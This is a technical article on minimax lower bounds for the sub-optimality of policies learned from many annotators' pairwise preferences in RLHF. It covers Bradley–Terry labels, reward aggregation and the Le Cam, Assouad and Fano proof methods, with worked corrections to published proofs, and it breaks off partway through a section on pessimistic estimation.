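# How many preference pairs per annotator are needed: lower bounds for policies learned from aggregated human preferences

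## Annotators, comparisons and the gap to be bounded

Developers train AI language models partly on human choices. A person reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better answer. A learning method uses many such choices to adjust the model so that it gives answers people would pick. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because people disagree about what makes an answer good and have time to judge only a limited number of pairs, the trained model will usually fall somewhat short of the best possible one. A lower bound is a mathematical statement of how far short it must fall, whatever learning method the developers use.

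### From choices to a policy

N people, called annotators, have each judged N_p preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with a label showing which the annotator chose. A policy takes a prompt and produces an answer, or a probability for each possible answer. A language model is a policy.

A reward is a number for how much an annotator values an answer. The method estimates each annotator's reward from that annotator's labels, combines the N rewards into one, and chooses the policy that maximises the result. Common practice is cruder and fits a single reward to everyone's labels at once. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give a simple case where this loses information. Half the population gives answers A, B and C the rewards 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. In the pooled labels every pair of answers splits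 50–50, so one can identify B as the compromise only by keeping track of who chose what.

Theoretical work nearly always makes the reward linear. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe each prompt and answer by a list of d numbers, the raw features, which in practice come from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. The reward is a weighted sum of them. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, extend this to many annotators. They first compress the d raw features into a much smaller number k, and then write annotator i's reward for answer a to prompt s as

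r_i(s, a) = θ_i1·ψ_1(s, a) + … + θ_ik·ψ_k(s, a).

All annotators share the features ψ, but each has their own weights θ_i, so every new annotator adds k unknown parameters. Rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, so any annotator's rewards for two answers differ by at most D = 2·R_max.

### How a reward difference becomes a choice

People are not perfectly consistent, so the theory needs a rule for how often an annotator picks the answer with the higher reward. All the work discussed here uses, at least as its main case, the Bradley–Terry model:

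P(annotator i chooses a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i(a) − r_i(b)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. If a is worth 1 more than b to an annotator, the annotator chooses a with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. The probability is 0.5 for a difference of 0, 0.88 for a difference of 2 and 0.993 for a difference of 5.

The formula also fixes the unit of reward. Someone who picks option a 88% of the time has, by definition, twice the reward difference of someone who picks it 73% of the time. The model therefore cannot represent someone who cares little but chooses very consistently. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) treats near-certain choosers as the people who care most. This is a substantial assumption, because adding up different people's rewards makes sense only if a unit of reward means the same thing for each of them.

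### Sub-optimality, and the worst case over problems

Let J(π) be the expected reward of policy π, averaged over prompts and over the answers that π gives. For a single annotator the reward is that annotator's own, and for several it is the aggregated reward. If π* is the best policy and π̂ the learned one, the sub-optimality of π̂ is

SubOpt(π̂) = J(π*) − J(π̂).

Sub-optimality is never negative and is measured in units of reward. A value of 0.1 means the learned policy's answers are worth 0.1 less on average than the best policy's.

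A lower bound on this quantity cannot concern one problem alone. A "method" that ignores all data and always gives answer a has zero sub-optimality whenever a happens to be best. So the theory fixes a family of problems and asks how a method does on whichever member suits it least:

inf over methods, sup over problems, of the expected SubOpt(π̂).

The sup over problems is a given method's loss on the problem in the family where it loses most, and the inf over methods is the smallest such worst-case loss across all methods. (Inf and sup are the minimum and maximum, extended to include values that a method can approach but never reach.) The expectation is over the random labels. A minimax lower bound is a number that this quantity cannot go below, so every method must lose at least that much on at least one problem in the family.

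In a toy family of two problems, one annotator compares answers a and b. In the first problem a is worth 0.5 more than b, and in the second b is worth 0.5 more than a. With no data, a method can only choose a with some probability p, so its expected loss is 0.5·(1 − p) on the first problem and 0.5·p on the second. The larger of these losses is smallest at p = ½, where both equal 0.25. With one preference pair, the best method follows the label, which is right 62% of the time, and the minimax loss drops to 0.5 × 0.38 ≈ 0.19.

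In the published bounds, a problem consists of the distribution of prompts, the compared pairs and the true weights. The coverage number Λ measures how poorly the compared pairs cover the answers the best policy would give. Zhu and colleagues, and later Park and colleagues, consider only problems where Λ is under a stated limit.

### Combining the annotators' rewards

With several annotators, somebody has to decide what "best" means. Park and colleagues use a family of rules with one adjustable number α:

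Agg_α(r_1, …, r_N) = (1/α) · log( (1/N) · Σ exp(α·r_i) ) for α ≠ 0,

and the plain average of the r_i for α = 0. As α → −∞ the rule tends to the smallest of the rewards, and as α → ∞ to the largest. The convergence is easy to check: for negative α, the aggregated reward sits above the minimum by at most log(N)/|α|, which vanishes as α becomes more negative. Negative α therefore favours the annotator who likes an answer least.

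Here are two answers and three annotators. Answer a pleases two of them and annoys the third, and answer b is acceptable to all.

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a | 2 | 1 | −1 | −0.07 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| Answer b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At α = −1, the value of answer a is −log((e⁻² + e⁻¹ + e¹)/3) = −log(1.074) = −0.07. Answer a is better under the average and at α = 1, but at α = −1 the third annotator's dislike is enough to make b better.

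Park and colleagues defend the family with axioms from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. One axiom, the Pigou–Dalton principle, says in its usual form that moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one should not lower the aggregate. That holds only for α ≤ 0. At α = 1, rewards of 2 and 0 aggregate to 1.43, while 1 and 1 aggregate to 1, so the unequal split scores higher. The rules with α > 0 are therefore hard to defend as fair, though they are mathematically convenient.

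The order of aggregation and expectation also matters. Park and colleagues aggregate the rewards of each answer, then take the expectation over answers. Zhong and colleagues first take the expected reward under the policy for each party (one person or a group with shared preferences), then aggregate. In their three-answer example, a policy that picks A or C with equal probability gives each party an expected reward of ½, so the minimum is ½, the same as for always answering B. Taking the minimum for each answer first gives the mixed policy a score of 0. With the average, both orders give the same result.

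### Each annotator's zero

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of a label depends only on differences between an annotator's rewards. Adding a constant to all of one annotator's rewards therefore leaves every label's probability unchanged. The constant cannot be identified from any number of comparisons, and each annotator has a separate one.

For the average this is harmless. Adding 2 to one of three annotators' rewards raises the average of every answer by 2/3 and leaves the ranking alone. For other values of α it can reverse the ranking. Take the table above and add 2 to both of annotator 3's rewards:

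| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.24 | 1.33 | 1.45 |
| Answer b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.84 | 1.17 | 1.64 |

All three annotators would choose exactly as before. The average reward is still 0.17 higher for a than for b, but Agg_α now ranks a above b at α = −1 and b above a at α = 1, reversing both earlier rankings. Park and colleagues' translation independence axiom does not help here, since Agg_α satisfies it only when everyone's rewards shift by the same constant.

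Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) generalized this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Let f be any rule that turns the list r of people's rewards for an answer into one number, and suppose the target f gives must be the same for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. Then, under mild conditions, f has to be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the rewards plus a constant. To see why, note that if r fits the comparisons, so does r + c for any list c of personal constants. The difference f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) between two answers therefore can't depend on c, so it is a function ψ of r₂ − r₁ alone. Setting c = −r₁ gives f(r) = f(0) + ψ(r). Substituting this back gives ψ(r + Δ) = ψ(r) + ψ(Δ), whose only continuous solutions are linear.

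The proposition as worded requires only that f *rank* the answers the same way for every c, which is slightly too weak to show that f is affine. The exponential of the average, for example, ranks answers exactly as the average does but is not affine. The argument does hold for the policies that Shirali and colleagues study, which maximise reward minus a penalty for straying from a starting model, because the probabilities in such a policy depend on the size of reward differences. Rankings alone would show only that f is an increasing function of an affine rule. Either conclusion excludes the minimum, Nash welfare (the product of people's rewards, or its N-th root) and Agg_α at every α other than 0. Among affine rules, Shirali and colleagues take the average as the natural choice because any other would weight people unequally, though they add that the choice is a social question and that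 a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

To use α ≠ 0, one must fix each annotator's zero with information from outside the comparisons, and the literature offers several ways to do this. Aouad and colleagues assume an "outside option" worth 0 to every annotator. Zhu and colleagues, who consider a single annotator, make the weights sum to zero, which sets the annotator's average reward to zero when every answer has its own feature. Zhong and colleagues add one fixed constant to all rewards and acknowledge that a different constant may change the best policy. Park and colleagues assume in one theorem that all annotators share a common lower bound on their rewards, which fixes the zero if everyone's worst answer reaches that bound.

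These anchors can lead to different choices. In the example, if b is the outside option, α = −1 picks b. If each annotator's worst answer is worth 0 instead, the rewards for a become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, those for b become 0, 0 and 1.5, and α = −1 picks a, by 0.49 to 0.30. The result under the second anchor also depends on which answers are included. If we add a third answer that all three annotators rank last, worth −2 to each on the scale of the first table, the same rule picks b again, by 2.5 to 1.93. The labels don't determine which anchor is right, so a bound for α ≠ 0 applies to a target that someone has partly chosen.

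### The people asked and the population behind them

A developer might want either of two things from N annotators. One is to serve those N people, for instance a panel whose views are the ones that count. The target is then the aggregated reward of exactly these N, and the only source of error is the limited number of pairs each has judged. Park and colleagues set up their bounds this way.

The other is to serve a population from which the annotators are a random sample. Aouad and colleagues, and Shirali and colleagues, take the population's average reward as the target. Aouad and colleagues support this choice with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, and note that adding up utilities has been the dominant way to define welfare in economics since then. This target introduces a second error, the difference between the annotators' average and the population's. Suppose the reward difference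 between two answers has a standard deviation of 1 across the population. The average over 100 annotators will then typically miss the population's average by about 1/√100 = 0.1, even if the developer knows each annotator's reward exactly. With 10,000 annotators, the miss is about 0.01. Collecting more pairs per annotator doesn't reduce this error.

In real data, one of the two numbers can be far larger than the other. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) cites a dataset from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes per user on average. Aiyer and Shao also assume no connection between a user's rewards on different tasks, so a vote on one task does not help estimate that user's reward difference on another. In such a setting, the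 number that matters is m, the number of an annotator's judgements that bear on the same reward difference, and m is usually far smaller than N_p.

The lower bounds show whether the unavoidable loss shrinks as N grows, given that each new annotator adds both new labels and a new unknown reward. They also show how fast the loss shrinks as N_p grows, and how it changes when the reward range widens, so that annotators may feel more strongly about the answers they compare.

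## How to prove a lower bound from problems the data cannot tell apart

Lower bounds for more labels, prompts and annotators extend the toy family of two problems, in which one label left a minimax loss of about 0.19. Their proofs follow these steps:

1. Choose problems from the family that have different best policies.
2. Bound the KL divergence between the labels these problems produce, which limits how well any method can tell them apart.
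3. Turn the remaining confusion into lost reward. A method that mistakes one problem for another outputs the wrong policy, and the wrong policy costs a known amount.
4. Tune the separation. Moving the problems further apart makes a mistake more costly but also rarer, and the best bound lies where the product of cost and frequency is largest.

### How much one label reveals

The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is the sum over outcomes y of P(y)·log(P(y)/Q(y)). It is zero when P and Q are the same. It adds up over independent labels, so 100 labels have 100 times the KL divergence of one label.

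Suppose an annotator's reward difference between two answers is x in one problem and y in another, with x and y a distance δ apart. Write σ for the logistic function. For a Bradley–Terry label, a little algebra gives

KL = σ(x)·(x − y) + log(1 + eʸ) − log(1 + eˣ).

This is zero at y = x, and its derivative in y is σ(y) − σ(x). The slope of the logistic function is σ(1 − σ), which never exceeds 1/4, so the derivative is at most |y − x|/4 in size. Integrating from x to y gives

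KL ≤ δ²/8.

For x = 0.5 and y = −0.5, the exact value is 0.122 and the bound is 0.125. The logistic curve is flatter at large reward differences, so a label provides less information than δ²/8 and the bound is still valid but loose.

### Two problems: Le Cam's method

One annotator compares the same two answers to a prompt, a and b, m times. In problem 1 the annotator values a above b by ε, and in problem 2 values b above a by ε. The two reward differences are 2ε apart, so each label adds at most (2ε)²/8 = ε²/2 to the KL divergence between the two problems' label distributions, and m labels add at most mε²/2.

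Let p₁ be the probability that a method picks b in problem 1, and p₂ the probability that it picks a in problem 2. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is

p₁ + p₂ ≥ ½·exp(−KL).

Let P and Q be the probabilities of a given set of labels in problems 1 and 2. Given those labels, a method adds P to the total error if it picks b and Q if it picks a, so p₁ + p₂ ≥ Σ min(P, Q). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (Σ √(PQ))² ≤ Σ min(P, Q) · Σ max(P, Q), and the last sum is at most 2. Jensen's inequality gives Σ √(PQ) ≥ exp(−KL/2), and the claim follows. A similar derivation in *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* shows that the larger of the two error probabilities is at least ¼·exp(−KL).

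A wrong pick costs ε, so the two expected losses sum to at least (ε/2)·exp(−mε²/2), and the larger one is at least half of that:

worst-case loss ≥ (ε/4)·exp(−mε²/2).

The right-hand side is largest at ε = 1/√m, where it equals e^(−1/2)/(4√m), or about 0.15/√m.

| Labels m | Separation ε | Lower bound | Lower bound via Pinsker | Worst-case loss of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
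| 100 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.0076 | 0.0125 | 0.017 |

Quadrupling the number of labels halves the loss. The last column shows the loss from majority vote, which picks whichever answer won more often, at the ε where it does worst (about 1.5/√m). No method does better on this family, because majority vote is the best way to tell +ε from −ε. The bound is therefore too low by a factor of about 2.2.

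Sharper inequalities recover part of this loss. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) raises the constant ½ in the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality to e^(−1/e), about 0.69, which lifts the bound from 0.15/√m to 0.21/√m. Pinsker's inequality, which *On f-Divergences* (2018) treats as a counterpart to Bretagnolle–Huber, gives p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1 − √(KL/2), which yields a bound of 0.25/√m. It is tighter than the original Bretagnolle–Huber inequality while the KL divergence is below about 1.6 (here it is ½), but it gives no positive bound once the divergence reaches 2. The exponential form stays positive for any finite divergence, so many proofs use it despite its worse constant.

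Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024) state the method for any loss in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*. They require that, for every decision, the losses in the two problems sum to at least 2Δ. Here a decision is a policy. A policy that picks a with probability q loses (1 − q)·ε in problem 1 and q·ε in problem 2, so the sum is always ε, and Δ = ε/2. Their bound is (Δ/2)·Σ min(P, Q). Averaging the two losses directly, as above, gives Δ·Σ min(P, Q), which is twice as large. Their bound is smaller because their proof uses only the probability that the loss is at least Δ, but it also covers methods that choose each new comparison based on earlier labels.

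### One unknown sign per prompt: Assouad's method

Now suppose there are k equally frequent prompts, each with two answers whose rewards for the annotator differ by either +ε or −ε. Each prompt has its own feature, so the reward has k unknown weights. Each pattern of signs defines one problem, giving 2ᵏ problems that correspond to the corners of a k-dimensional cube. The annotator gives n labels, n/k per prompt.

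The loss on the worst pattern is at least the average loss over all patterns, so we can draw the signs by independent coin flips and bound the average. The labels on other prompts are then independent of the sign on prompt j, and only the n/k labels on prompt j help to find it. By the two-problem calculation, a method gets that prompt wrong with probability at least ¼·exp(−nε²/(2k)). A mistake costs ε on one k-th of the prompts, and summing over the k prompts gives

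worst-case loss ≥ (ε/4)·exp(−nε²/(2k)).

This is largest at ε = √(k/n), where it is about 0.15·√(k/n). The factor √k appears because the labels are divided among k unknown signs.

With k = 10 prompts and n = 1,000 labels, the bound is 0.015. If all 1,000 labels concerned a single prompt, it would be 0.0048, smaller by a factor of √10. A two-problem proof on the same ten prompts, in which only one sign is unknown, would give 0.0015, because a mistake would affect only a tenth of the prompts.

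For the same total number of labels, the bound is larger when the labels are split unevenly across prompts. If prompt j has n_j labels, its best separation is 1/√n_j, and the bound becomes 0.15 times the average of 1/√n_j. With two prompts, the bound is 0.021 if each has 50 labels and 0.032 if one has 90 and the other has 10.

The method requires the loss to be a sum with one term per sign, where each term satisfies Chen and colleagues' condition whenever its sign flips. Policy loss has this form if each prompt has its own unknown. The construction for a single annotator with poor coverage keeps this structure but adds a third answer to each prompt.

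### Many rival problems: Fano's method

Sometimes there is just one decision to make, but many candidates for it. Fano's method uses a list of M problems such that, for any two of them and any policy, the losses sum to at least 2Δ. A policy can then lose less than Δ in at most one problem on the list. A method that usually loses less than Δ therefore also identifies the true problem among M, and that takes about log M of information. In the form that Chen and colleagues give,

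worst-case loss ≥ Δ·(1 − (I + log 2)/log M),

where I is the mutual information between the problem and the labels. It is at most the largest KL divergence between any two problems on the list.

Suppose a prompt has M answers, one of which is worth ε more than each of the others, and there are n labels on randomly chosen pairs. Each choice of the best answer defines a different problem. The KL divergence between any two of these problems is at most nε²/(2(M − 1)), because most labels don't involve either of the two candidate answers. Le Cam's method gives a lower bound of 0.15·√((M − 1)/n). Fano's method with ε² = (M − 1)·log(M)/n gives the same bound for M = 10, but 0.53·√((M − 1)/n) for M = 1,000. With 999 inferior answers, some will look good by luck, which Le Cam's method doesn't account for because it compares only two candidates.

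Fano's method also works on the k prompts above. For k ≥ 8, the Gilbert–Varshamov bound from coding theory guarantees a set of at least 2^(k/8) sign patterns, any two of which differ on at least k/8 prompts. Such a set is called a packing. Using it in Fano's formula gives a lower bound of about 0.01·√(k/n) for large k, the same rate as Assouad's method but with a constant 15 times smaller.

Le Cam's method is enough when one reward difference limits the loss, and it is the easiest of the three to check. When the loss is a sum over separate unknowns, Assouad's method gives the dependence on dimension with a usable constant. Fano's method suits a single decision among many alternatives, or a loss that doesn't split into such a sum.

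### The classical result for comparisons

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) applies Fano's method to d items, each with an unknown quality score between −B and B that all judges share. Each item has its own parameter, so d is both the number of items and the number of features. The data are n labels on pairs chosen in advance. Under the best choice of pairs, the squared error of the estimated scores, summed over items, is of order d²/n, or d/n per item.

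The lower bound depends heavily on which pairs the judges compare. These comparisons form a graph whose points are the items, with two points joined if someone compared them. The Laplacian of this graph is the matrix L for which vᵀLv is the average of (v_a − v_b)² over the n labels, for any list of scores v. If v is the difference between two candidate score lists, the δ²/8 rule gives KL ≤ (n/8)·vᵀLv. So when L has a small eigenvalue, the scores can change a lot along its eigenvector while the distribution of the labels barely changes.

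The packing uses those directions. Shah and colleagues start with strings of zeros and ones, any two of which differ in at least 1% of their places, and assign each place to one eigenvector of L. For the part of the bound that depends on the graph, they divide each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue. This stretches the poorly measured directions so that differences along each direction are equally hard to detect.

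If judges compare all pairs equally often (a complete graph) or compare every item with one common reference item (a star graph), the error is of order d²/n. If they compare items only with their neighbours in a chain, the error is at least of order d³/n. The same lower bound holds if the items are split into two groups, with all pairs compared within each group but only one pair compared across them. Shah and colleagues also ran three experiments on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, with 140 workers each, on the areas of circles, people's ages and distances between cities. The complete graph did best and the chain worst.

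The good result for the star depends on the Bradley–Terry model or a similar one. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) studies broader models without a fixed formula linking scores to choices. In these models, even if the graph is connected, no amount of data guarantees a correct estimate when a constant fraction of the items are never compared with each other. This applies to a star, because all the other items are compared only with the reference.

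The constants are far too small for planning. The proof puts a factor of roughly 0.00001 in front of d²/n, whereas the factor ranged up to 9 in Shah and colleagues' simulations. Their KL bound also has a constant ζ where the Bradley–Terry calculation has 1/8. Using ζ lets the bound cover other choice models, but ζ grows with the reward range. At D = 5, ζ is about 38, some 300 times larger than 1/8, and the lower bound shrinks in proportion. (The printed theorem for the summed squared error omits the 1/ζ that its proof produces.) For Bradley–Terry, replacing ζ with 1/8 removes the 1/ζ factor from the lower bound but raises the minimum n.

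### Two problems for preferences along several criteria

*Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) uses just two problems to prove a lower bound that depends on the numbers of objects and criteria. People compare q objects on c criteria, such as the speed and comfort of a self-driving car. A policy is a random mix of objects, and it should beat or tie every object on every criterion. Its shortfall is how far its lowest win probability lies below ½, and its loss is its shortfall minus the smallest shortfall any mix could achieve. Each of the n labels compares a random pair of objects on a random criterion. Once n is at least of order q⁴c, every method has a worst-case loss of at least a constant times √(q²c/n). A simple method matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor.

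The construction groups the objects into pairs. In all pairs but one, the first object wins with probability ½ + γ on criterion 1 and ½ − γ on criterion 2, so choosing either object leaves a shortfall. Objects from different pairs tie. The two problems differ only in the remaining pair. In problem 1 its objects tie on both criteria, and choosing one of them leaves no shortfall. In problem 2 they conflict as in the other pairs, but with γ/q in place of γ, and the best mix has a shortfall of γ/(3q − 2).

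Only about 4n/(q²c) of the labels fall on the comparisons that differ, which is why q and c appear in the bound. If we treat the criteria as N annotators with N_p = n/N labels each, the bound becomes a constant times q/√N_p, and the number of annotators cancels. The target is then the annotator whom the policy serves worst.

One step needs a correction. Bhatia and colleagues take the separation between the problems to be γ/(3q − 2), the gap between the smallest shortfalls achievable in each, but a single policy can do fairly well in both. An even split over the special pair is optimal in problem 1, so it has no loss there. In problem 2 its shortfall is γ/(2q), which exceeds the smallest achievable by γ/(2q) − γ/(3q − 2). Its total loss over the two problems is thus (q − 2)/(2q) of the gap, and no other mix has a smaller total. The lower bound keeps its rate, but its constant is between a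 quarter and a half of the published one.

### From reward error to policy loss, and where proofs go wrong

Shah and colleagues bound the error of estimated scores, but this does not by itself bound policy loss. Suppose an annotator's reward for *a* exceeds that for *b* by either 2.0 or 2.2. After 100 labels the KL divergence is at most 100 × 0.2²/8 = 0.5, so no method can reliably tell which gap is correct. But *a* is better in both cases, and a majority vote picks it almost every time, so the policy loss is practically zero.

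A small reward error doesn't guarantee a small loss either. Zhu and colleagues show that the error of the standard maximum-likelihood reward estimate shrinks like √(d/n), but they measure that error only in the directions that the compared pairs cover. They also give problems where the policy that maximises the estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, for every n above 1. Such a policy can pick an answer that has a high estimated reward only because annotators have rarely compared it. A proof of a lower bound on sub-optimality must therefore check the separation in policy loss from the start.

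The most basic mistake is to use problems that share a best policy, and it is easy to miss when there are several annotators. Suppose three annotators' reward differences between a and b are 1, 1 and either +0.1 or −0.1. The labels may never reveal the sign of the third difference, but the average favours a in both cases, so choosing a loses nothing.

A proof can also go wrong by using problems outside the family it claims to cover. The best separation in the two-answer example was ε = 1/√m, but a reward difference cannot exceed D. With one label and D = 0.5, the best separation would be ε = 1, which exceeds D. The proof must use ε = 0.5 instead, which lowers the bound from 0.15 to 0.11. The theorems of Shah and colleagues and of Bhatia and colleagues require minimum sample sizes because, with fewer labels, the constructed scores or probabilities would leave the allowed range. Similarly,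 if the family limits the coverage number Λ, one must check that the constructed problems satisfy that limit.

With many annotators, the most important mistake to avoid is counting only one person's labels when a method can pool everyone's. Suppose 100 annotators label the pair 25 times each and all have the same reward difference. A proof that used only one annotator's 25 labels would give a lower bound of 0.15/√25 = 0.030. That bound is false, because a majority vote over all 2,500 labels has a worst-case loss of about 0.34/√2,500 = 0.007. The KL divergence has to include every label whose distribution changes between the problems, which gives the correct bound of 0.15/√2,500 = 0.003. Labels from different annotators are interchangeable unless the problems give each annotator a separate unknown.

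## The bound for a single annotator

When one annotator spreads n labels evenly over k prompts, Assouad's method gives a lower bound of 0.15·√(k/n) on the loss. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form with an extra factor, the coverage number Λ, to account for poor coverage.

### The coverage number

Write φ(s, a) for the d raw features of answer a to prompt s. For each of the n preference pairs, let x be the features of one answer minus the features of the other, and let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the pairs. Let u be the average over prompts of the best answer's features. The coverage number of a problem is

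√(uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u),

and the family in the theorem contains every problem whose coverage number is at most Λ.

Suppose there is one prompt with three answers, whose features are (1, 0) for a, (0, 1) for b and (0, 0) for c. Out of n = 100 pairs, 98 compare b with c and 2 compare a with c. Then Σ is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.02 and 0.98. The coverage number Λ is 1/√0.02 ≈ 7.1 if a is the best answer and 1/√0.98 ≈ 1.01 if b is. So n/Λ² is 2 if a is best and 98 if b is best, which is the number of pairs that include the best answer. In larger problems, n/Λ² is still a rough count of the useful labels.

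The same formula describes how errors carry over from the data to the policy. If w is the error in a method's estimated weights, its estimate of the best policy's reward is off by w·u, and its estimates for the compared pairs have a root-mean-square error of √(wᵀΣw). The coverage number is the largest possible ratio of the first error to the second. If the coverage number is 7.1, a method with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the compared pairs may be off by as much as 0.71 on the best policy's reward.

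One weakness of the definition is that it uses the features of the best answer, although labels depend only on feature differences. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two answers with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison between them tests the second feature, the only one that differs, yet the coverage number of the first answer is infinite because no comparison tests the feature they share. The upper bound below avoids this by subtracting a reference list v from each answer's features. With v = (1, 0), the coverage number drops to 1.

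### The theorem and its hard instances

Theorem 3.10 of Zhu and colleagues covers d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n ≥ CdΛ². Under these conditions there are features for which every method has a worst-case loss of at least

C·Λ·√(d/n).

C stands for unspecified positive constants, which need not be the same in the two places.

The proof uses S = d/3 equally frequent prompts, each with three features of its own and three answers. Answer a₁ has the first feature, a₂ has the second and a₃ has none, so the reward for a₃ is always 0. No answer has the third feature. Its weight only makes all the weights sum to zero, as the family requires. Each prompt has a hidden sign:

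| Answer | Reward if the sign is − | Reward if the sign is + | Share of the prompt's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1/d | 1/d + 2Δ | 2/Λ², against a₃ |
| a₂ | 1/d + Δ | 1/d + Δ | 1 − 2/Λ², against a₃ |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | all |

If the sign is minus, a₂ is best by a margin Δ, and if it is plus, a₁ is best by the same margin. The annotator mostly labels pairs that include a₂, whose reward is the same for both signs. Only the comparisons between a₁ and a₃ help identify the sign.

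These problems belong to the family. A prompt where a₁ is best contributes Λ²/2 to the squared coverage number, a prompt where a₂ is best contributes 1/(1 − 2/Λ²), and the squared number is the average of these contributions. For Λ ≥ 2 the second expression is at most 2 and the first is at least 2, so the coverage number never exceeds Λ/√2. (Strictly speaking Σ has no inverse here, because no pair tests the third features. No answer uses them either, so one can leave them out of the calculation.)

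Flipping one prompt's sign moves the reward difference between a₁ and a₃ by 2Δ. By the δ²/8 rule, each label on that pair adds at most Δ²/2 to the KL divergence. The prompt has n/S labels, of which a share 2/Λ² concern this pair, so

KL ≤ (2n/(SΛ²))·(Δ²/2) = nΔ²/(SΛ²).

Whichever answer a policy gives, its losses under the two signs sum to at least Δ. Assouad's method and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality then give

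worst-case loss ≥ (Δ/4)·exp(−nΔ²/(SΛ²)).

Zhu and colleagues set Δ = Λ√(S/n), which makes the exponent −1. Since S = d/3, the bound becomes

Λ√(S/n)/(4e) ≈ 0.053·Λ·√(d/n).

The published proof does not specify the constant because the KL bound it takes from Shah and colleagues has an unspecified factor. The calculation above uses 1/8 for that factor. The proof also changes Δ/4 to Δ/2 between consecutive lines without explanation. Δ/4 is correct, and the error does not affect the rate.

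This construction can give a larger constant than 0.053. Reducing Δ by a factor of √2 raises the constant to 0.062, and using Pinsker's inequality with that Δ raises it to 0.10. The family's coverage condition also allows a₁ to appear in a share 1/Λ² of the pairs instead of 2/Λ², which raises the constant by another factor of √2, to 0.14.

Someone planning a labelling effort can use the bound to see how n and Λ trade off. With d = 12, n = 10,000 and the constant 0.053, the bound is 0.0037 at Λ = 2 and 0.018 at Λ = 10. Lowering it from 0.018 to 0.0037 by collecting more pairs of the same kind would take 250,000 labels in total.

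### How many pairs the proof needs

The condition n ≥ CdΛ² keeps the margin Δ below a constant, but that isn't enough to keep the constructed problems inside the family. Zhu and colleagues assume throughout that the squares of the true weights sum to at most B², and the proof takes B = 1. The weights for all the prompts count toward this sum, so Δ has to shrink as prompts are added.

When every sign is positive, the squared weights in the construction sum to

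2/d + 6Δ + 14dΔ²/3.

For large d the last term dominates. Keeping it below B² with Δ = Λ√(S/n) takes about 14d²Λ²/(9B²) pairs, which grows with d² rather than with d as in the theorem. The proof has an even stricter requirement, Δ < 1/(6d), which means n > 12d³Λ². At d = 12 this uses only about a quarter of the permitted sum of squares, so the requirement is much stricter than necessary.

Some of the cost comes from the particular rewards in the table. Suppose instead that a₁ is worth +Δ or −Δ and the other two answers are worth 0. A wrong choice still costs Δ and the KL divergence is the same, but the squared weights sum to only 2SΔ². Then 2d²Λ²/(9B²) pairs are enough for the same bound. With Λ = 2 and B = 1, the three calculations give these minimum numbers of pairs:

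| d | Proof's requirement, Δ < 1/(6d) | Published rewards, exact sum of squares | Rewards of ±Δ and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 83,000 | 2,500 | 128 |
| 48 | 5.3 million | 22,500 | 2,048 |
| 192 | 340 million | 283,000 | 32,768 |

No fixed constant C makes the printed condition correct for this construction. By the exact sum of squares, the minimum number of pairs is about 50dΛ² at d = 12 and about 370dΛ² at d = 192. The condition would be correct for a family that limits each reward separately, as −R_max ≤ r ≤ R_max does, or one in which B² may grow in proportion to d. Another choice of features might allow a proof of the bound from fewer pairs with B fixed, but the published proof doesn't supply one.

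With 50 pairs, 12 features and Λ = 2, the formula 0.053·Λ√(d/n) gives 0.052. But 50 is smaller than every number in the first row of the table, so the published proof doesn't support that figure.

Making Δ as large as the weights allow still gives a valid bound. With the published rewards, Δ is 0.08 and the bound (Δ/4)·exp(−nΔ²/(SΛ²)) is 0.020. With rewards of ±Δ and 0, Δ can be 0.35 and the bound is 0.060. The figure of 0.052 is below 0.060, so it is a valid lower bound in this case, though for a different reason from the one in the paper.

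The true worst-case loss is greater than 0.060. Half of the 50 pairs involve a₁, which leaves about six useful labels for each of the four prompts. If a wrong choice loses 0.35, following the majority of six labels loses 0.12 on average. Guessing without data would lose 0.18, so 50 pairs remove only about a third of that loss on these problems.

### What pessimistic estimation achieves

Pessimistic maximum likelihood, as used by Zhu and colleagues, reaches the same rate in Λ, d and n. The method first computes the weights θ̂ that make the observed labels most likely. It then forms the set of all weights θ whose predictions on the compared pairs lie within a distance f of those of θ̂, where f is of order √(d/n). With high probability, this set contains the true weights. The method scores each policy by its lowest expected reward over the set and chooses the policy with the highest score.

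Write Ĵ(π) for the score of policy π. The loss splits into three parts:

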